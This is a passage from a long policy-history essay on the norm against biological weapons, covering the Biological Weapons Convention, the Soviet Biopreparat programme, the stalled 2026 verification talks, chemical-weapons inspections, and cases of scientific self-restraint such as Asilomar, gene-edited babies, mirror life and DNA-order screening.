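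Many officials also doubted that the weapons had much military value. Infected soldiers can fight for days before they fall ill, and a change of wind can carry germs to the wrong people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to be able to retaliate in kind. According to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also argued that if the United States perfected a cheap weapon of mass destruction, poorer countries could copy it and threaten a superpower they could not otherwise challenge.

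If biological weapons were useless to the United States but dangerous in other countries' hands, this was probably because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons probably would have worked, since secret American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that one aircraft could spread an infectious agent over a very large area. Bill Joy took Nixon's decision to renounce them as his model for giving up dangerous knowledge, but the decision required little self-denial because Nixon thought he could do without them.

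In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA employee had disobeyed the president's order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

### What the convention forbids and what it lacks

The American decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. According to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, the convention has 189 member countries and no independent inspection body.

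Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also may not make weapons or equipment to deliver these germs or toxins. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited using biological weapons in war, but many states had reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

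The ban depends on purpose, so a company may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, but an army may not grow the same strain for a bomb. An inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out what it was for, and the treaty sets no quantity limit that would settle the question.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Since 1987 members have promised to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not send them. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the treaty's permanent staff, a support unit in Geneva, has three full-time posts and a fourth until 2027. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people.

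### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace the expansion partly to scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the country's leaders in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. His own field gained money and modern equipment as a result.

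In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director, later wrote that it employed about 30,000 of the roughly 60,000 people in the whole programme, which included military laboratories. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. By his account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months if the leadership had ordered it to prepare for war.

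Biopreparat made some real medicines, which provided an innocent explanation for its buildings and purchases. Many junior employees were told only that they were doing civilian research, while others were told that they were developing defences. Only a minority knew that the aim was to make weapons, so most of the 60,000 people did not have to decide whether to break the norm against biological weapons.

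On 2 April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

American officials suspected the truth by 1980 and asked for an explanation, but they could not send anyone to look. Meselson found the story about meat plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues reported that most victims had been in a narrow zone stretching about four kilometres downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock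 had died farther along the same line. Meselson had changed his mind within two visits, which is some evidence that access to a site can settle a dispute.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms-control agreements. In January 1991 he let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites, where they saw a chamber for testing explosives and heard from a researcher about work on smallpox. Their hosts still denied everything. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account.

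President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an offensive programme and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. They visited civilian ones, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and its government has since resumed denying that the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

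### What the Soviet secrecy shows

The norm did not prevent the Soviet violation. At most, it made the Soviet government ashamed to admit to its programme, Biopreparat, and even that is uncertain because the government kept most military work secret, including legal work. Exposure might also have led the United States to restart its own programme, which was a reason to hide Biopreparat regardless of shame.

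Secrecy did reduce the programme's value, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having, and its army cannot train widely with it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found little evidence of a settled Soviet plan for using these weapons. The norm may therefore have kept them away from ordinary military units without stopping their production. Anthrax kept in secret is still dangerous, and a leak from a Soviet military facility killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

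Some participants believed the United States was cheating too. Alibek says he did until December 1991, when he toured American sites and saw abandoned buildings and civilian laboratories. The American government may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has written that double agents working for the FBI told Moscow a secret American programme was continuing. Like many players in the public-goods experiments, Soviet scientists may have seen no reason to follow a rule they thought others were breaking.

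Inspections could have corrected that mistake among the scientists, but they might not have changed the minds of those in charge. Alibek says that after the tour his superiors wanted a report that accused the Americans anyway.

The programme also shows how long a large group can keep a secret. If 1,000 people knew what Biopreparat was for, the secret would have an even chance of lasting sixteen years only if each person had less than a 1 in 23,000 chance of revealing it in any given year. Fear, privilege, patriotism and closed borders evidently made Soviet scientists about that discreet. Scher and colleagues' plan to rely on whistleblowers would be more realistic in countries that scientists can leave freely.

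### Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. By then it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and had loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons freely in the 1980s but did not use the biological ones. American officials had warned him of severe retaliation if he used weapons of mass destruction, and that threat explains his restraint at least as well as a norm does.

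The ceasefire gave United Nations inspectors far more access than any ordinary treaty would, yet Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors found from trade records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted production in July 1995 and gave details of the weapons after Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons industry, fled to Jordan in August. One plant, Al Hakam, had passed as an animal-feed factory when inspectors first saw it in 1991.

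South Africa became a full member of the convention in 1975, and its army began Project Coast in the early 1980s. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it through private front companies. Its scientists mostly prepared poisons, such as anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum toxin in drinks, to kill individual opponents of apartheid. Basson's medical training had taught him a clear norm against this work. He later said in his defence that he had been a soldier following orders, and a criminal court acquitted him in 2002. In March and Olsen's terms, his roles as doctor and soldier had different rules, and he chose to follow the soldier's.

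Neither the norm nor the treaty restrained the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a catastrophic war was coming and taught followers that killing could benefit the victims spiritually. From 1990 the group tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the group had grown a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. It turned to the nerve agent sarin, which killed at least thirteen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

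Aum's members were the kind of people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Society's disapproval could not restrain them because they expected that society to perish. The police had received complaints about the group for years but did not raid its sites until after the subway attack. People had escaped harm from the group's anthrax only because its members lacked skill.

### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

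The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. Members held a special conference in 1994, and a United Nations working paper from it records general support for a legally binding instrument, with declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important parts. Negotiators spent more than six years on the text. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted occasional visits to them and faced investigations if another member made a serious accusation.

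In July 2001 the American government rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence secrets and companies' confidential information. Drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement.

The technical objection to inspections is serious, because a cheat could keep one vial, destroy everything else before a visit and start again afterwards. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium by weight because nobody can grow more of it. A single bacterium dividing every half hour, with unlimited food, would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. The same steel tanks can make vaccine or anthrax, and staff can sterilise them in hours. In Project Bacchus, which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001, the Pentagon tested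 how easy concealment was. Its team bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert without attracting attention.

According to this argument, an unreliable inspection could be worse than none, because a clean report would reassure everyone about a guilty state. Inspectors who mistook legitimate laboratories for weapons plants would also discredit themselves. False suspicion is a real danger with biology. In 2003 the American government told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, relying heavily on an informant who had made them up.

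Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections can deter without being certain to succeed. If each visit had only a 10% chance of revealing something, yearly visits would have a 79% chance of doing so at least once in fifteen years. This calculation assumes that the visits are independent, and a disguise that fools one team will often fool the next. But inspectors can also interview staff, compare purchases with declared work and ask why a vaccine plant needs bunkers. Disguising the work of Biopreparat's 30,000 people would have been much harder than disguising a few rooms, as the Nevada team did.

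The false claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories also helps the case for inspections. Inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 invasion found no evidence of the laboratories. They could not prove that none existed, but their reports were more accurate than the intelligence.

The two sides were partly talking about different threats. Inspections have a reasonable chance of exposing a state that wants tonnes of agent, bombs and trained soldiers, but little chance of finding a very small group with little equipment. The protocol could have made another Biopreparat much riskier without reducing the threat from groups like Aum. Even a successful inspection would have needed a government willing to act on it, and in 1990 Britain and the United States already knew a good deal but chose to keep quiet.

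### The talks in late 2026

For two decades after 2001, members barely discussed verification in formal negotiations. In 2021 the United States proposed a group to study measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events, the researcher Richard Guthrie's reporting service. The 2022 review conference created the present working group, which covers seven subjects, including verification, and decides by consensus.

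The working group will not create an inspectorate soon. Its draft report of October 2025 recommends a second group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The second group would consider mandatory declarations, site visits, investigations and perhaps a new organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032 according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), unless members called a special conference earlier. Governments would then have to adopt and ratify its proposals.

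In August 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what the second group should discuss: forbidden activities, germs and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. By then they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreement on each part is provisional, and any member can still block the whole report.

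Some of the remaining disputes are about verification. The United States has questioned the words "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Others are about trade. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over transfers, in which some states want easier access to materials and technology and others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

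Governments struggled to agree even on how to encourage good conduct among scientists. A sentence in the 2025 draft welcomed a voluntary code, the Tianjin guidelines, as a useful model. In August the United States proposed deleting that sentence, while China wanted the group at least to "acknowledge" the code.

The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, remains hopeful, but he warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether they could achieve more through the Geneva Protocol.

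### Accusations that nobody can settle

Without inspectors, states rely on their own intelligence and accuse one another. In its 2024 compliance report, the American State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It also expressed concern about Chinese research with possible military uses and said that Iran had not given up its intention to do offensive work. Russia, China and Iran deny such accusations. The published report contains little evidence that an outsider could check, and other governments have reason to want such evidence because American claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion were wrong.

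Since 2022 Russia has claimed that the United States funded laboratories in Ukraine to develop biological weapons, which Ukraine denies. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about a violation, and in November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate. *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing American intelligence director, published material in June 2026 on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. Studying pathogens is legal if the purpose is peaceful, so neither the number of laboratories nor the pathogens they held establishes a breach.

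The United Nations secretary-general can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not a programme that hasn't used any. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and fifteen other states asked for a review of the procedures for these investigations, which date from 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). An update could improve investigations or make them easier to obstruct.

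All these governments deny having biological weapons. India and Pakistan proudly announced their nuclear tests in 1998, but no state today claims a right to have biological weapons. As with nuclear testing, the denials are good evidence that a norm exists but poor evidence that states comply with it.

### Chemical weapons, which have inspectors

The ban on chemical weapons, by comparison, combines an old norm with real inspections. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that military uselessness cannot explain why states came to treat gas as special. People had denounced many new weapons as barbaric and later accepted them. But governments had agreed in 1899 not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread gas, before such shells had been tried in battle. Later critics could appeal to that promise, even though armies broke it in spirit and then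 openly during the First World War. Gas was also a form of poison, which people had long associated with treachery.

In Price's account, the controversy made leaders reluctant to integrate gas into their forces, which left them less ready to use it in the Second World War. But both sides in Europe also feared retaliation. In the 1930s Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Price explains such cases partly by a belief that the rule protected only "civilised" nations, but the lack of a deterrent is a simpler explanation.

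The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Inspectors have watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. Any member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none is known to have done so.

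In August 2013, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people, and possibly more than 1,400, with sarin near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention soon after, while the United States was threatening to bomb its forces. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed, but it did not declare everything. Investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine on Douma in 2018. American missile strikes followed both attacks. Russia used its veto to end one international investigation, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

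Inspections in Syria therefore removed most of the arsenal without preventing further use, and they are still producing results. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the destruction of 42 munitions from Assad's programme in August 2026 and the restoration of Syria's rights in the organisation. The new government wanted to cooperate and so made progress that Assad's government had prevented.

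In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent Soviet scientists developed. Britain blames Russia for that attack and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and says that Russian troops use riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies all three accusations. In November 2026 the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* described the norm against chemical weapons as under more pressure than at any time since states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

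States have openly broken the ban on chemical weapons, which has inspectors, while nobody has confirmed that any state has used biological weapons in war since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. Inspections may still help, since this difference could have other causes. Chlorine works within minutes, is easy to obtain and can drive people out of cellars and trenches, so it was useful to Assad in a way that plague was not. A small biological attack might also pass for a natural outbreak, so the record may miss some.

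### Did states simply find the weapons useless?

Besides the norm, the main explanation for states' restraint is that most never saw much use for biological weapons. These weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. A government with nuclear weapons has a more dependable deterrent, and most governments without them have no enemy they would want to attack with an epidemic. If that is the reason for their restraint, the convention is a shallow treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense.

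This explanation fits Nixon's decision well but not the Soviet programme, since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still spent heavily on biological weapons for two decades. Iraq also considered biological weapons useful enough to load into missiles. Even when a weapon has little military value, that does not reliably prevent its use. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, points out that chemical weapons have killed thousands since 1993, although most people think they have little military value.

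CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for preventing the widespread adoption of biological weapons that many people had feared. The claim is plausible but cannot be tested directly, because nobody can observe a world without the treaty. The best available evidence comes from the states most interested in these weapons. The Soviet Union and South Africa built programmes as members, and Iraq did so after signing, so the norm failed to restrain the governments that were most tempted. Nobody knows how many other governments it kept from being tempted.

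The norm against biological weapons and their low usefulness also reinforce each other. Because the weapons are disgraceful, a government cannot parade them, threaten anyone with them or practise with them openly, which removes most of the reasons for having them. Because they seem to offer so little, few officers or scientists would advance their careers by arguing against the norm. If the weapons became more useful, it would be easier to tell whether the norm or their low usefulness had been restraining governments.

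When the working group met in August, its chair mentioned recent reports of people using artificial intelligence to design viruses not found in nature. Scientists might learn to make agents that are faster-acting, more predictable or harmless to the attacker's own population. A government that had avoided biological weapons for practical reasons would then lose those reasons. Its neighbours might learn of its change of mind only from an outbreak or, as with Biopreparat, from a scientist who fled.

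## Limits that scientists have set on their own research

Biopreparat's scientists worked for a government that wanted weapons, but most biologists work in universities and companies, where they choose much of their own research and depend on one another for jobs, grants and publication. Several times, these researchers have agreed not to do work that some of them wanted to do. One unwilling member can undo such an agreement, so it works only if the profession can hold everyone to it.

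### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a way to move genes between species that was simple enough for many laboratories to copy.

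In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce this moratorium, but no breach came to light in the seven months before they reviewed it.

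About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, attended the review in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Researchers would use sealed cabinets and filtered air for riskier work, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. Some participants resisted, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted to drop the moratorium. Concern about legal liability, as well as conscience, seems to have helped the others to agree, after a session in which lawyers described what a laboratory might owe an infected worker.

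In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, made the norm a condition of funding. Its guidelines set four levels of physical containment, banned some experiments and required each institution to have a safety committee. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants and gave up his post as head of a division after he gave two patients abroad genetically altered bone-marrow cells in 1980 without his university's approval.

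Breaches were detected less reliably than they were punished. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it months later.

Critics objected that the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. The Asilomar organisers confined the discussion mostly to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that treating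 the matter as a technical question of containment helped scientists keep control of it and fend off legislation.

The guidelines also did not bind private laboratories, which could follow them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, passed its own ordinance in 1977.

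The moratorium is therefore good evidence that a profession can pause its research, but weaker evidence that it can abandon it permanently. Researchers gave up a few months of work, and most expected to resume it. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, so we don't know how long the restraint would have lasted if the experiments had proved dangerous.

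### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. The medical benefit was slight, because sperm washing can already prevent a father from infecting his child. But any harmful change could pass to the girls' children. A third edited baby was born in 2019.

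By 2015, there was a norm against creating babies from gene-edited embryos. That year, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty.

Several scientists outside China knew about He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies or about the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford researcher, says he told He it was a bad idea. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, replied to news of the pregnancy that he would rather not be kept informed. Stephen Quake, who had once supervised He at Stanford, urged him to obtain ethical approval. Stanford later cleared Porteus and Quake of wrongdoing. Some of these scientists strongly disapproved, but none of them alerted the public or the Chinese authorities.

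These scientists had apparently internalised a norm against editing babies but not a duty to report someone who was about to do it. They had no obvious place to take their concerns, felt bound by confidentiality and could believe that a Chinese ethics committee had approved the work. Colleagues who know about a breach raise p in the decision model only if they are willing to tell someone.

He Jiankui may not have thought he was breaking the norm. He drew up his own ethical principles for embryo editing and cited a 2017 report in which the American national academies said that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions. He believed he could meet those conditions, though most of his peers took them to mean that trials should wait.

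His peers condemned him within hours, but the twins had already been born. More than a hundred Chinese scientists called the experiment crazy in a joint letter, his university dismissed him, and no journal published his results on the twins. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and found that the group had forged ethics documents.

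China then wrote the norm into law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo can be imprisoned, for up to seven years in the worst cases. The World Health Organization published recommendations the same year, including an international system for reporting illegal or unsafe research, which would address the problem of people knowing about such work and staying silent. Private funding remains a gap, because researchers in this field need not depend on public funders. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

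### Mirror life

Scientists have been quicker to set a limit on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands, and living things almost always use the same one. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

Nobody has made a mirror microbe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that one might be dangerous because enzymes, cell receptors and important parts of the immune system recognise molecules by their shape, and so might fail to detect or destroy it. The microbe would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, but a sufficiently robust one might survive and spread.

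In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to Common Dreams, they also asked funders not to pay for the work. Several of the group had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

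Adamala and her colleagues argued against their own project before any rule prohibited it, which is better evidence of an internalised norm than a promise made under pressure. But they gave up little, because *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the field as minor, lightly funded and decades from success. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sees no practical benefit in mirror life at present. Mirror molecules could lead to longer-lasting drugs, but the warning did not extend to research on them.

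Some scientists think the warning was one-sided. AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, reported one researcher's complaint that it included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many existing drugs that might work. If he is right, the danger may be smaller than feared. Such disagreement also makes the limit vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist who thinks the risk is small can go ahead even if the others hold back.

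Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal in February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar. So far the limit seems to have held. The scientists writing in Think Global Health say that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. However, they helped to lead the campaign, and their claim covers only work that scientists discuss openly.

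Institutions have responded more slowly and in different ways. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In the same article, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which it expects to prepare the way for government action.

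The American government has gone further. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points to a footnote that includes creating mirror organisms. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, offenders can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Institutions must also monitor some research that the government doesn't fund.

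The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Its wider restrictions are contentious, and infectious disease specialists warn in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) that stopping carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Like the 1976 guidelines, the clause on mirror organisms began as a warning from scientists and became a condition of public funding. It also has the same weakness, since a private donor could still pay for the work at a laboratory that takes no federal money.

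### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have tried to keep dangerous sequences from their customers. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that a virus's published genetic code could be enough to recreate it. A few years later private groups wrote screening software that manufacturers could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

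A company that screens DNA orders compares each one with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, whose own company screens orders, calls the arrangement largely an "honor system". He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so companies that uphold the norm can lose business to competitors that ignore it. He also warns that artificial intelligence can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the database.

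Each company that doesn't screen also weakens the protection the others provide. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those would catch a particular order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the DNA. Trying up to five suppliers in turn would raise his chance to about 81%, but it would stay at 28% if the first refusal led to his arrest. Reporting refused orders to the police could therefore matter as much as persuading more companies to screen.

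The attacker would have an even better chance if he knew which companies did not screen orders, so Monrad and colleagues want to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. That makes stigma harder to use, because anyone who publicly shames a careless supplier also tells attackers where to order.

American rules have relied on funding here too. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, but a presidential order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

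- Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a government standards institute has verified.
- They must check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years.
- Suspicious orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

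A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy but see ways around it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) relays Kevin Esvelt's warning that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that biologists can alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy doubts that the standards institute will get enough money for the work.

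The law still does not require screening for privately funded buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require it of all gene-synthesis companies, and there is a separate House bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories of an open letter asking Congress to require screening. These manufacturers have accepted the norm and want enforcement to stop competitors from profiting by breaking it. Cooter and Ostrom described this relationship between law and norms.

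An American law requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders would not reach every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA-synthesis companies at about 34%. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American buyers, but a company that sells only elsewhere would not have that incentive.

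### How often restraint is really restraint

A few famous cases can make scientists look more restrained, or more reckless, than they are. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys a broader range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", weather weapons, a Soviet computer network and a planned bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The survey also lists most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered.

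Few of these cases clearly involve conscience. Maas sorts the deliberately abandoned technologies into ten groups and mentions risk or treaties as a reason for only three, one of which includes nuclear aircraft, which were also expensive. For the others, he cites cost, infighting among officials and the availability of alternatives. He thinks genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure mattered in "a few cases", but reputation and public pressure are external. He also lists delayed technologies, including English sawmills, which inventors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

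Maas argues that such lists probably understate restraint, because people forget weapons that were proposed but never built. Some cases may have left no records. He also warns that historians may assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in fact somebody chose not to pursue it.

A list of abandoned technologies also has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the attempts at restraint that failed. Nobody can use it to work out how often restraint succeeds. Some of the successes it includes are doubtful too. One entry is a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but historians have found that villagers kept many guns throughout the period.

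A fair count would include every technology that scientists tried to limit, whether or not they succeeded. In early 1939, for example, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists not to publish work on the chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published, and the agreement collapsed, although American journals began to withhold such papers the following year. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

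Research on bird flu is a mixed case, because the researchers kept to the limit they set themselves, but it was only temporary. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then resumed in countries that allowed the work. The American government later suspended funding for some of this research, restored it in 2017 and has now banned it again.

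### When a profession can hold its members to a limit

The cases differ in how many people could break the limit, who controlled the money and how much the researchers lost by waiting.

| Limit | Who could break it | Who controlled the money | What waiting cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists, many of whom knew one another | Mostly public funders | A few months | No known breach |
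| Bird-flu experiments, 2012 | A few specialised teams | Mostly public funders | A year of their main work | Kept, then lifted |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Any team with embryologists and common laboratory tools | He raised his own funds | The fame of being first | Broken |
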